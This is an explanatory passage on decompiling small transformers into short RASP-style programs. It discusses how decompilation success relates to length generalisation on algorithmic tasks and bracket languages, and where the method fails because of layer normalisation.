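Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted a model as length-generalising if it was at least 90 percent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best, along with some others for comparison. Models generalised on 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and decompilation recovered a program for all 8. They also generalised on 14 of the 17 formal languages, and decompilation recovered programs for 9 of those. No model in this main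 comparison that failed to generalise yielded a program.

The match was less exact when they retrained models for the eight algorithmic tasks with ten random seeds each. Six of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Runs that generalised | Runs decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying a string with no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
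| Reversing a string of different tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting up from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At least one decompiled model for the reversal task and both decompiled models for interleaved votes failed to generalise, so a model can have a short program that doesn't work on long inputs. The results for the most frequent character show an advantage of programs over circuits. The ten models had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten decompiled to the same program, because a program does not record which head did the computation.

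The success criterion explains some of the link between generalisation and decompilation, because the program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens. If a model makes erratic mistakes beyond 50 tokens, a short program is unlikely to reproduce them, even if the model uses a simple method on shorter inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that did well up to 50 tokens and poorly beyond. When the program had to match only on the shorter inputs, three of the six passed. The other three failed, although they answered almost every short input correctly. These three are better evidence that accurate models can lack a simple program.

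### Short programs and length generalisation

These results bear on a conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to generalise to longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. The reasoning is that training favours simple solutions. If the simplest solution for short inputs also works for long ones, the model should learn it. If the only general solution is complicated, the model may learn something that works only at the lengths in its training data.

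Earlier tests compared tasks to see whether the ones with short programs were also the ones on which transformers generalised. They could not show that the models ran those programs. Decompilation provides some of this evidence. For sorting, finding the most frequent character and checking depth-four brackets, the extracted programs are close to what the theory predicts.

The conjecture describes only a tendency, since models can fail to generalise even on tasks that a short program solves. Counting up from one number to another is such a task, but only one of ten runs with the same settings generalised. For copying a string with no repeated tokens, the same short program was available to two models of different sizes. The model with two layers and one head per layer scored 99.1 percent on the longest inputs, while the larger model, with four layers and four heads per layer, scored zero.

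The method can also fail to find a program for a model that generalises. The clearest case is D3, the bracket language with a depth limit of three. Changing the 4 in the D4 program to a 3 gives a program that solves D3, and the trained model was 100 percent accurate at every length tested. Decompilation still failed because making layer normalisation linear changed the model's behaviour.

The depth limit is probably not the cause, since decompiling worked on the D2, D4 and D12 models. The D3 model also had only one head and vectors of 16 numbers, while the D4 model had two heads and vectors of 256. Perhaps the D3 model used layer normalisation to magnify small differences between shares, as some of the hand-built bracket checkers do. Training D3 models with the D4 settings and several random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

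Four other languages also had models that generalised but depended on layer normalisation. One of them is the set of strings over 0, 1 and 2 that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s, including none. To recognise it, a model must find the last symbol that isn't a 2 and check that it is a 0. Running counts alone don't identify that symbol, and theory predicts that C-RASP has no program for this language. Huang and colleagues note that they did not design an especially hard test for this language, so the model's perfect score may overstate how well it generalises.

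### How far the bracket result reaches

All the bracket languages in these experiments have a single bracket type, so a running balance is enough, and the D4 program computes one with flat attention. With two types, a model would also have to check that the types agree. It could match each closer to its opener, or use the flat-attention solution that Wen and colleagues described, in which matched pairs cancel. Decompiling a model trained on two types would show which method it uses, provided the model still works with linear layer normalisation. This condition is restrictive because the flat-attention solution relies on layer normalisation to restore the scale of its sums.

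The seed experiments covered only the algorithmic tasks, so they don't show whether bracket models trained from different starting weights yield the same program. There is some sign of variety. In the D2 and D12 models, the attention heads weighted openers and closers unequally, which led to more complicated versions of the D4 program. Wen and colleagues found that attention varied widely between training runs on two-type brackets. Extracting programs from models from different training runs could show whether they use different algorithms or the same one in different forms.

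The models are also small, with at most four layers and vectors of at most 256 numbers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied, but they find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. The program they recovered for copying a string with no repeated tokens gives this some support. At each position, it finds where the current token occurred earlier and copies the token that followed it, which is what attention heads called induction heads do in language models.
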